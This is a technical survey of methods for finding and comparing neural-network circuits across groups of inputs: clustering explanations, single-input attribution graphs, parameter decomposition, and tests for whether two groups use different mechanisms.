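Different distance measures can rank the same pairs of prompts differently. Suppose prompts A and B use 10 edges each and share 5, while prompts C and D use 100 edges each and share 90.

| | Edges on which they differ | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 0.67 |
| C and D | 20 | 0.18 |

Squared distance between vectors of zeros and ones counts the edges on which they differ, so A and B are closer than C and D. Jaccard distance divides that count by the number of edges that either prompt uses, so C and D are closer. Jaccard distance is usually more sensible for comparing circuits, because C and D share most of their edges. Squared distance can also separate prompts with many active edges from prompts with few, a difference that may only reflect the prompts' lengths.

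Rai and colleagues state that they used Jaccard distance for all their clustering algorithms. But standard k-means on principal components uses Euclidean distance, so it is unclear how they applied Jaccard distance in their main results. Anyone who repeats the analysis should try both distances.

### Choosing the number of clusters

K-means returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, even if the data contain no groups. For their mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues chose K with the gap statistic, which compares the real data with random points. Let W(K) be the sum of squared distances from each vector to the centre of its cluster. It normally falls as K rises, because more centres leave each vector closer to one of them. The gap is

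Gap(K) = average of log W(K) over random datasets − log W(K) for the real data.

If a third cluster reduces W by 30% in both the real and the random data, the gap stays the same, and the reduction comes only from adding a centre. Rai and colleagues used 20 random datasets, with points spread evenly over the same range as the real vectors. They chose the smallest K for which K + 1 clusters gave no clear improvement.

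The result depends heavily on the data and the algorithm. The table shows the chosen K for four mixtures. Agglomerative clustering merges small clusters, and divisive clustering splits large ones. SVD is closely related to principal component analysis.

| Mixture | Variants | K-means (principal components) | K-means (SVD) | Agglomerative | Divisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two tasks | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
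| Qwen, three tasks | 8 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama, four tasks | 13 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Llama, entity binding only | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On smaller mixtures with two or three variants, the gap statistic gave a median of 10 clusters. This is possibly because real vectors are rarely spread evenly, so they can look clustered next to evenly spread random points even when they form no separate groups. Rai and colleagues therefore set K to the known number of variants for their tests within tasks. Those results show how DCD-Cluster performs when K is correct, but a researcher with an unlabelled dataset doesn't know the correct K.

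They also searched only from K = 2 to K = 20, so the procedure could never return a single group. A researcher who wants to know whether to split the dataset at all should include K = 1 and compare the resulting circuits with circuits from random groups.

Sometimes no value of K is right because the mechanism changes gradually. When Qwen answered questions about one object in a list of eight, circuits for neighbouring positions had Jaccard indices of 0.60–0.76, but the index for the first and eighth positions was only 0.41. DCD-Cluster gave the first and last positions their own clusters and divided the middle ones among the rest. Because boundaries within such a range are partly arbitrary, showing how the circuits change with position is more informative than assigning them to clusters.

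### Small clusters

K-means can miss a rare mechanism. Suppose each explanation is a single number, with 1,000 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2 and 10 unusual inputs at 4. With K = 2, giving the unusual inputs their own cluster leaves a total squared distance of about 333. Splitting the large group in half and adding the unusual inputs to the nearer half leaves only about 145, so k-means, which minimises this total, favours the second grouping. With K = 3, the unusual inputs get their own cluster. Trying a larger K than seems necessary helps to find rare mechanisms, as does looking at the inputs furthest from their cluster centres, which PCX does with outliers.

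Small clusters also make the circuits less reliable. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find the circuit for each single variant, but a mixture of eight variants left only about 75 prompts per cluster. If the scores are as noisy as in the earlier example of small classes, the standard error rises from 4% of the mean to 12%. Two circuits from clusters of this size can differ considerably by chance. Random groups of the same size are also a useful control here because their circuits are equally noisy.

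The clusters also depend on what else is in the dataset. In Llama's mixture of four tasks, questions about the first and eighth objects in a list shared a cluster, according to one part of the paper by Rai and colleagues, though another part describes them as separated. When the mixture varied only in position, the two were clearly separated. Large differences between tasks can use up the available clusters, so clustering again within each cluster may help.

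### Assigning new inputs

A set of cluster circuits explains a new input only if someone can tell which circuit applies. Rai and colleagues leave this problem open. In their tests, they ran every circuit on every prompt and, to check coverage, took the highest faithfulness score for each prompt. This isn't a good way to assign prompts, because a circuit that scores 1.5 would be chosen over one that scores 1.0, even though the second matches the network better. Choosing the best of several circuits also raises the average score even when the groups are random.

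A simple alternative is to compute the new input's explanation and find the nearest cluster centre, as PCX does. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, show how to express the confidence of such an assignment and explain it. If oₖ is the squared distance from the input to centre μₖ, the probability of cluster c is

P(c) = exp(−β·o_c) / [exp(−β·o₁) + exp(−β·o₂) + …],

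where a larger β gives more decisive answers. Take two clusters with centres (1, 0) and (0, 1), set β to 1, and suppose the new input's explanation is (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.05 and 1.45, which gives a probability of 80% for the first cluster.

The two squared distances differ by 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, which is a weighted sum of the entries. The first entry therefore contributes 1.8 toward the assignment, and the second contributes 0.4 against it. With more clusters, Kauffmann and colleagues write the calculation as a small neural network and pass relevance back through it, much as SpRAy does for a classifier. In DCD-Cluster, the same approach could show which edges place a prompt in its cluster.

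This probability assumes that the input belongs to one of the clusters. An explanation at (10, 9) is far from both centres, with squared distances of 162 and 164, yet it gets a probability of 88% for the first cluster. A researcher should also check the distance and leave very distant inputs unassigned. PCX makes this check when it labels a prediction as ordinary or as an outlier.

How much work it takes to assign a new input to a cluster depends on the explanation. DCD-Cluster needs a counterfactual prompt for every new input, which is easy to generate from a template but difficult for ordinary text. ACC++ doesn't need one, and tracing a prompt takes 5–10 seconds in GPT-2 and about a minute in Gemma-2 2B. Average linkage has no cluster centres, but a researcher could compare the new circuit with each cluster's representative. But Franco and colleagues clustered only name prompts that the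 model answered correctly, so a prompt it gets wrong may not belong to any of their clusters.

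## Explaining single inputs with parts shared across the dataset

Clustering puts each input in one group, even if the network uses several mechanisms on it, and the researcher has to choose the number of groups. Researchers can instead explain each input separately. They can still compare the explanations if all of them draw on the same set of parts. These parts can be the network's edges, internal features learned from the whole dataset, or pieces of the weights.

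### Circuits for one input

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) searches for the edges behind a language model's answer to a single question. Like ACC++, the method finds a separate circuit for each prompt, but it scores edges the way the pooled workflow does, without the averaging.

On the task of supplying a name, circuits of 1,000 edges found from single prompts, without averaging, recovered on average less than 50% of GPT-2 small's performance on those prompts, while one circuit of the same size found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the performance on the dataset. An edge can score highly on one prompt by accident, because derivatives are noisy and the scores ignore how edges act in combination. Averaging over many prompts reduces these errors, but it also lowers the scores of edges that matter on only a few prompts.

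Single prompts also produce the extreme faithfulness scores discussed earlier. Wu and Barez therefore use a different measure, normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

NDF(C) = 1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(G′)|, 1).

Here m(G) and m(C) are the scores of the full network and the circuit on the prompt, and m(G′) is the full network's score on the counterfactual prompt. NDF lies between 0 and 1, and it penalises a circuit equally for scoring too high and too low. The table shows three multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Each score is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, rounded to two decimals.

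| Question | Full network | Counterfactual prompt | Circuit | Usual faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, the circuit is off by 0.14, more than the 0.12 gap between the two prompts, so its NDF is 0. Because NDF still divides by that gap, a near match can count as a complete failure. In the earlier example, the circuit was off by only 0.04, but the gap was 0.01, so NDF would also be 0. However, one such prompt can no longer dominate an average.

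To find better circuits, Wu and Barez use best-of-N sampling. They rephrase the question nine times, score the edges on each of the ten versions, and build a circuit from each set of scores. They then run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, reached an average NDF of 0.6 on MMLU. When they scored the edges on the original question alone, they needed about 200,000 edges (51.7%) to do as well. Averaging the ten sets of scores was no better than using the original question alone, possibly because averaging lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording.

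The figure of 0.6 is probably somewhat too high, because the method selects and evaluates each circuit with the same measure on the same question. A useful control would be to choose the best of ten randomly altered sets of scores, which would also raise the average. Wu and Barez do have some evidence that the circuits aren't accidental. For one randomly chosen name prompt, the circuits from different wordings and the circuit from the whole dataset each had 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all of them. Another 23 were missing only from the circuit for the original wording.

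They also tested whether NDF predicts the effect of an intervention. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they ablated the gender-related features found in a circuit. Ablating the features from the best of each prompt's ten circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 on the logit scale, compared with 0.23 for the worst.

NDF checks only one score. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter target by estimating a subgraph of a chosen size that approximates a model's full output. Either way, a list of thousands of edges is hard to interpret, because an edge shows that one component influences another but not what information passes between them.

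### Attribution graphs from a shared dictionary

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build explanations from internal features that people can often recognise. They learn these features with a transcoder, a wide network that imitates the feed-forward layers while keeping few of its units active at a time. Each unit is a feature, and the full set of units is the dictionary. In their version, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the output of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared error of the imitation plus a penalty on active features, summed over the dataset. The largest dictionary for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred are active at each token.

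The dictionary is the same for every prompt, but the graph is not. On input x, the effect of feature s on a later feature t is

A(s, t; x) = aₛ(x) · wₛₜ(x),

where aₛ(x) is the activation of s. This is zero for most features, so they drop out of the graph. The weight wₛₜ(x) also depends on the prompt, because attention determines which positions pass information to which. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed at its values for that prompt. The effects then add up exactly, so the input to each feature is the sum of the edges leading into it.

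For example, suppose features p and q feed into t with weights of 2 and 3. On one prompt, p has an activation of 1.5 and q is inactive, so t receives 3 from p. On another, q has an activation of 1 and p is inactive, so t receives 3 from q. The graphs for the two prompts show different causes for the same value of t. An average over both prompts would show a contribution of 1.5 from each feature, which is wrong for both prompts.

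One published graph shows how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Separate paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads through features that promote that word's first letter in the correct position, and the paths meet at features that promote "DAG".

When the transcoder replaced all the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts, all of which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. To explain the model's output on a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of each layer's output back in as "error nodes". The output then matches the original exactly, but the graph doesn't explain where the error nodes' values come from. Matching outputs also don't guarantee that the mechanism is the same, so the researchers tested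 the graphs by changing features in the original model. The effects were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that produces such a graph from a single prompt, without a dataset or counterfactual inputs. It works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It has the same limitation with attention, since the graphs show what information moves between positions but not why the model moves it. Two prompts could therefore have similar graphs even if the model computed where to attend in different ways. ACC++ complements *circuit-tracer* by covering that part of the computation.

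### From graphs to fixed weights

If the weights between features were the same on every input, one table of weights could replace all the separate graphs. Researchers can compute such a table by multiplying each feature's write direction by the read directions of other features, and they call the results virtual weights.

A model has far more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose a two-dimensional layer carries three features, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A unit that reads the second feature gets a virtual weight of −0.5 from anything that writes the first, even if the two features are unrelated. Researchers call such weights interference weights. On any one prompt, most of them have no effect because their sources are inactive, but they all appear in an input-independent table. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues found the table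 harder to interpret than the graphs, although they used it to explain how a model adds small numbers.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer that can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh it. Only some large weights are useful, so size alone is a poor guide to whether a weight is useful.

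The researchers therefore measured two other properties of each weight, both averaged over a large body of text. Its effectiveness is how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the loss. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. The explanation is still long. The table has about 331 million virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model, and the helpful virtual weights alone outnumber those parameters.

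These averages also have the problems of pooled analysis. A weight that matters only for a rare group of inputs can score very low on both measures. Helpfulness can cancel out in the average, because a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

### Splitting the weights into components

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits the network's weights instead of its activations. If θ is the list of all the weights, APD looks for components P₁ to P_C, each as long as θ, that add up to it. For each input x, it estimates how much each component contributes to the output and adds up only the k highest-scoring ones to get a reduced set of weights, κ(x). Training minimises three quantities:

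- the squared difference between θ and P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C
- the difference between the network's output on x with the weights θ and with the weights κ(x)
- the complexity of the components in use, which is roughly the number of independent directions they read from and write to in each layer.

In the small ReLU network from earlier, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), let P₁ contain the weights into and out of the x₁ + x₂ unit, with zeros elsewhere, and let P₂ contain those for the x₁ − x₂ unit. The network needs only P₁ for the input (1, 2), only P₂ for (1, −2), both for (2, 1), and neither for (−2, 1). Grouping inputs by the components they require therefore sorts them by mechanism without any clustering, and (2, 1) can belong to two groups.

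Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network compresses five input features into two dimensions, with a separate column of weights for each feature. APD recovered all five columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, whereas singular value decomposition could have found at most two components. But the recovered columns were about 11% too short, and the training was fragile in this small network. In a network with 40 features in ten dimensions, the average similarity was 0.996 and the columns were about 6% too short.

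A second network had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Each neuron had to serve more than one input, but APD still found a component for each of the 100 functions. When the researchers ablated half of the components, the output usually changed little if they spared the ones that an input needed, but the error rose sharply if the ablated half included those. Some components also contained part of a second function. This was more common when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers, although APD still found components that spanned both layers.

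*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaces the contribution estimates with random ablations. Its method is less sensitive to its settings, avoids the shrinkage and can handle slightly larger models.

### Decomposing a whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al.) extends this work to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, each with one direction to read from and one to write to, plus a small remainder. A second network predicts the importance g of every piece at every token, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each piece by some number between g and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from off to fully on.

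The output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of strengths. Nobody can test them all, so VPD tries random combinations and searches for the most damaging ones. Two of the five terms in its objective penalise changes in the output, one for the random combinations and one for the damaging ones. The other three penalise the total importance of the pieces, how often each piece is important, and the size of the remainder.

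The frequency term discourages pieces that take part in two unrelated computations. A piece that is fully important on n tokens in a batch adds a penalty of n · log₂(1 + n). Two pieces that are each important on seven different tokens add 2 × 7 × 3 = 42, but a single merged piece, important on all 14, would add 14 × log₂(15), or about 55. Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming activations were strongly positive or strongly negative along the piece's input direction.

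Requiring any combination to work rules out lookup tables, in which a separate invented component produces the right output for each input but has nothing to do with the real network. A lookup table would work perfectly with all the other components off, but it would fail with some of them partly on.

The same demand lets researchers combine explanations. If the network needs the pieces in set S₁ for input x₁ and those in S₂ for x₂, a network that keeps both sets should still give nearly the right output on both inputs. In principle, researchers could start with explanations of single inputs, combine them into an account of a narrow behaviour such as closing brackets, and continue towards a global explanation.

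The decomposition of the language model used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 at each token. The table shows how well the network predicts text with different pieces switched on.

| Weights in use | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
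| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original network had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the pieces marked as important miss a good deal of what it learned. The search for damaging combinations is a harder test. After 20 search steps, the output had a KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.83 from the original. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so pieces marked as unimportant can still ruin the output together. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear how much robustness is needed to combine explanations. They don't expect complete robustness, because a thorough search can exploit tiny effects that would never matter in practice.

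One example shows why the choice of ablation matters for a single input. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. When the researchers looked for the pieces behind this prediction and switched off the rest, 14 were enough. But the same 14 failed completely when the search could set the strengths of the other pieces. In their announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues say this casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods. Wu and Barez's circuits, for example, only have to work under one kind of ablation.

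As of late 2026, this 67-million-parameter model appears to be the largest language model anyone has fully decomposed this way. A later hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, uses the same model and pieces. Transcoders have been practical for much larger models, so they are currently the more realistic choice for most language models.

### Groups defined by their parts

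Shared parts remove several of the difficulties with clustering. Each part defines its own group of inputs, those on which the network uses it. The groups can overlap, which suits prompts such as "226 − 68" that fit several of the arithmetic rules described earlier. We don't have to choose the number of clusters, and for a new input, we only have to calculate which parts the network uses, not assign the input to a cluster.

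With transcoders, though, the groups depend on dictionary size. A larger dictionary tends to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, so two prompts that share a mechanism can have different features in their graphs. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their language model, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. VPD kept using 6,500–7,000 pieces even when they increased the number available eightfold, so its groups are less likely to result from the researcher's settings. VPD would still have trouble separating mechanisms that the network uses at every token, or always uses together, because the network never uses one without the other.

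### Rare groups

Researchers fit the parts to pooled data, so dilution can affect the dictionary itself. When a dictionary can hold only a limited number of features, training can favour one that slightly reduces the error on many inputs over one that greatly reduces it on very few. The explanation of a rare input can then be poor, even though computing it involves no averaging.

Attribution graphs at least show when the dictionary misses something, because whatever it misses goes into the error nodes. Hanna and colleagues caution that a graph may lack important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from these nodes. Comparing the error nodes' share of influence across known groups of inputs would show which groups the dictionary represents poorly. VPD allows a similar check because its pieces and remainder add up to the original weights, so a mechanism it missed must be in the remainder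 or mixed into other pieces. Both checks require some of the rare inputs. This is a serious limitation because one purpose of such research is to anticipate problematic behaviour before anyone encounters it, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

Using the network's own neurons as the parts avoids fitting a dictionary. Researchers had largely abandoned neurons because many respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron can still have the same effect in unrelated contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on one about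 John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

### Summarising thousands of explanations

Single-input explanations are also long. Ameisen and colleagues can remove about 90% of a graph's nodes while losing only 20% of the behaviour it explains, but the smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. With VPD, the network uses pieces about 105,000 times on a 512-token text. Nobody can read thousands of such explanations, so they need to be summarised.

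Averaging the graphs would bring back cancellation, dilution and merging. A list of every part that any input uses would eventually cover the whole network, and it wouldn't show which inputs use which parts. Researchers who work with single inputs already group the explanations instead. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) clusters the small circuits around each neuron into "modes". For example, one neuron associated with Colorado also has a rare mode associated with tornadoes.

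These methods therefore mostly delay the splitting. Instead of forcing every input into one group at the start, the researcher can compute the explanations first and then group them separately for each part or behaviour. This helps when several mechanisms contribute to the same output. It matters less when the inputs fall into a few clearly separate groups, because one circuit per group is then much shorter. Bushnaq and colleagues also propose applying VPD to a chosen subset of the data, which might take far less compute than decomposing the network for all of it. This would give a regional explanation, and the researcher would again have to decide which inputs belong together.

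## Testing whether two groups use different mechanisms

The circuits for two groups will almost always differ, no matter how a researcher forms the groups. Circuits for two samples of the same group differ too, so a difference in edges is weak evidence that the network computes its answers differently for the two groups. Testing what the circuits do gives stronger evidence.

### Several circuits for one task

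Suppose six edges raise the score of the right answer by 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points, and the network gives that answer whenever the total exceeds 4. The first two edges add 5 points and the other four also add 5, so each set is a circuit that can produce the right answer on its own. The two circuits share no edges, but the network uses all six edges on every input, so both circuits are parts of one additive mechanism.

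A search method picks one of the possible circuits, and its choice can depend on arbitrary details. ACDC, a widely used method, visits the edges one at a time and replaces each edge's activation with its value on a counterfactual prompt. If this changes the output by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. When two edges carry the same information, ACDC removes the one it visits first, and the other then becomes essential.

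Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed only the order in which ACDC visits the attention heads within each layer of GPT-2. On the task of supplying a name, the circuits averaged 353 edges. Together they contained 608 different edges, but only 174 appeared in every circuit.

They then searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. Their method gives every edge an on/off switch and leaves the network's weights unchanged. It trains the switches so that a few edges solve the task while the rest contribute zero, and it adds a penalty when a new circuit reuses edges from an earlier one. For the name task, it found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.04, and both scored the right name higher on every test prompt. Pairs of circuits for eight other benchmark tasks had accuracies of 91–100% and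 Jaccard indices of 0.05–0.11.

Chen and colleagues also prove that large networks contain several such circuits for a task, assuming that the contributions of edges are roughly additive. The number of possible subsets grows so fast with the number of edges that many subsets produce nearly the same total, as in the example with six edges. They conclude that a network has many competing mechanisms for a task, all active in normal operation.

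Their results support the narrower conclusion that many subgraphs can solve the task. They tested each circuit with the rest of the network set to zero, a state that never occurs in normal use. The second circuit also doesn't work as an independent alternative to the first. When they removed the first circuit from the full network, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing.

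The circuits also had more in common than their low overlap suggests. Only 11 edges appeared in the circuits from all 20 searches, but those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy. Three of them, which form a path through the first feed-forward layer and one late attention head, achieved 86.7%.

When the researchers excluded these three edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. But when they separated the prompts by name order, they found small working circuits for each order without the three edges. They take this as evidence that the edges aren't essential. Splitting the prompts may instead have made the task easier. If the recipient's name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by always choosing the first name, even if the full network does something more general.

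A stricter target leaves fewer possible circuits. With another method that trains switches, the two least similar circuits for the name task had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when the target was only the right name, and 0.34 when the target was the network's probabilities for every possible next token.

### A copying task with rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* thoroughly tests whether differences between circuits matter. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should then copy the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, whose midpoints range from about 2.4 to 100 occurrences per million tokens of training text. A control condition mixes the bands, with common words appearing more often. The copying rule never changes, and the researchers matched word lengths across bands.

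They ran ACDC on three separate samples from each of the five conditions, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest did so only 30–67% of the time, so its results are harder to interpret.

At first, the circuits looked specialised. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. In the four larger models, rare words also produced larger circuits. In the largest model, an average of only 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all five conditions.

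The researchers tested whether the differing edges had different functions. They started with the core, the edges found in all five conditions, then added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

| Model | Jaccard index within bands | Jaccard index between bands | Gain on the same band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
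| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Edges from one band helped the other bands almost as much as their own, while the same number of random edges added only 1–3 points.

The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but in every model the gain on the same band equals the gap between the core and the full circuit. The added sets therefore probably contained everything outside the core, including edges shared by two, three or four conditions. It would be unsurprising if these shared edges helped several bands.

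Another result supports the same conclusion without this problem. In every model above 70M parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit. This left almost none of the gap for edges found in only one condition to close, even on their own band.

These edges were also unstable, with between 87% and 93% of them appearing in only one of the three samples from their band. A second attribution method ranked most of them too low to belong in a circuit of that size, but ranked most of the core edges high enough. The simplest explanation is that many edges have little importance, and small changes in the input affect which of them ACDC keeps.

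Circuits from different samples of the same band also worked equally well on each other's test prompts. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges found in any of a band's three circuits appeared in all three.

### Swapping internal states

The researchers also tested the full models without using any circuits. In an interchange test, they ran the model on two prompts with different answers and copied the activations at the last token of the first prompt into the run on the second. If the model then gave the first prompt's answer, the copied activations carried that answer in a form the second run could use.

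In the four larger models, this worked at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The success rates of swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Swaps in the first three layers never changed the answer to that of the other prompt, so the result depends on which layers the researchers swap.

This is good evidence that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but weaker evidence that the model computes the answer in the same way for each band, because the reported swaps took place in late layers, where the prediction is largely determined. Two different mechanisms that represent their answers in the same format would also pass this test.

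Word frequency did have one real effect. Predictions settled later for rare words, by about 0.06 of the network's depth in the smallest model and 0.29 in the largest. The same mechanism can therefore take longer on some inputs, so a difference in timing alone doesn't show that there are two mechanisms.

### How small a difference the study could detect

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a difference that existed. The researchers therefore built the control task described earlier, in which small transformers either copy a word or recall a memorised answer. They trained ten models, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they checked that the two rules depended on different parts of the model. In six of the seven models, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not recall, while ablating the feed-forward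 blocks in those layers damaged recall but not copying.

The tests detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for different rules failed to transfer and had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule. But this control doesn't show that the tests can tell apart two mechanisms that share most of their parts, and such overlap is probably more common in language models.

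For the frequency bands, the researchers estimate that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The estimate is approximate because it treats comparisons that share circuits as independent.

The test did find that edges helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 1.6–2.9 points, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers attribute this to the type of ablation, which replaces activations with their values on a counterfactual prompt. When they replaced activations with zero instead, the advantage disappeared. This evidence is convincing for the 160M model, where the edges still added 12.7 points on both their own band and the others. In the three largest models, the edges added less than half a point on any band after zero ablation, so there was little effect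 to compare.

In the 1B model, a third type of ablation, which uses mean activations, produced a gain of 42.7 points on the same band and 35.8 on the others. This gap is larger than the original one, but the results varied too much for it to be statistically significant. The study therefore gives good evidence against large differences between the bands, but it can't rule out small ones.

The researchers repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which should continue with "are". Band-specific edges were again 94–99% as helpful on other bands as on their own. The same-band advantage was statistically significant only in the 410M model, where it was 1.9 points. Rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits, as they had in the copying task, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

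### Keeping only the selected edges

The method researchers use to evaluate a circuit can change the result more than any difference between groups. Suppose a circuit contains one of an attention head's 50 outgoing edges. An edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and ablates the other 49. A source-level evaluation keeps all 50, because it keeps every outgoing edge of any head with at least one edge in the circuit.

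*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports the core's accuracy at both edge level and source level. In the largest model (1.4B), accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 85 percentage points higher at source level, so most of the core's apparent success in that model came from edges that ACDC had not selected. In the smallest model, accuracy was 22 points higher at source level than at edge level.

Source-level evaluation is particularly misleading for comparing groups. If two circuits contain different edges from the same components, it runs the same network for both, so transfer will look perfect even if the groups depend on different connections. Source-level scores can still help test whether a set of components is sufficient, but they can't show that particular edges are.

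### Mechanisms that differ in one stage

Two groups can also share part of a mechanism. *Same Task, Different Circuits* compares how three models that accept both images and text perform the same task in each form, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The circuit for each form consists of attention heads and neurons at particular positions in the prompt. Across five tasks, the image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components on average.

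The researchers divided each circuit into the components that process the data (the image or list), those that process the question, and those at the last position, where the model produces its answer. They then swapped one part at a time between circuits. For instance, they ran the text circuit with its question components replaced by those from the image circuit. As a baseline, they inserted the same number of random components instead.

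| Part of the circuit | Overlap between image and text | Effect of exchanging the part |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Almost none | Faithfulness falls to the random baseline |
| Question | 12% | Little change |
| Answer | 38% | Little change |

The overlap figures subtract the overlap that random circuits of the same sizes would have. The question parts had little in common but could still replace each other, so low overlap again didn't show that they functioned differently. The data parts could not replace each other, even in a lenient test that kept the exchanged components active at every position in the data. The researchers did this because image patches don't correspond to individual words.

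The models therefore seem to process images and text differently at first and then use similar mechanisms to answer the question. Comparing only the whole circuits would not have shown where this difference lay. The activations for an image come to resemble those for the matching text only in later layers, often too late to influence the answer. Copying these later image activations back into earlier layers raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text.

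### A procedure for comparing two groups

These studies suggest five steps, with the cheaper checks first:

1. **Repeat the extraction within each group.** Find at least three circuits per group from separate samples, using the same method and settings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least five for models with a billion or more parameters. Keeping only the edges that appear in most of a group's circuits removes much of the noise.
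2. **Compare with random groups.** Mix the inputs, divide them randomly into groups of the same sizes, and find circuits for those.
3. **Test transfer edge by edge.** Run each group's circuit on the other group's test inputs, with every unselected edge ablated. Compare the result with the other group's own circuit, and also with a second circuit from that group.
4. **Ablate the group-specific edges.** Remove them from the full network and measure the damage to both groups.
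5. **Swap internal states between groups.** Copy activations from one group's inputs into runs on the other's, and compare the success rate with swaps inside each group.

The table shows what each outcome supports.

| Step | Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Circuits differ as much within groups as between them | The difference in edges may be only noise |
| 1 | Circuits are more alike within groups | The group affects which edges the method selects, but their function may be the same |
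| 2 | Random groups differ as much as the real ones | Splitting the data explains the difference |
| 3 | Both circuits transfer | Each circuit is sufficient for both groups, so one mechanism is plausible |
| 3 | Only one circuit transfers | One mechanism may contain the other, or they may partly overlap |
| 3 | Neither circuit transfers | The groups depend on at least some different connections |
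| 4 | The damage is limited to the edges' own group | The network needs those edges for that group only |
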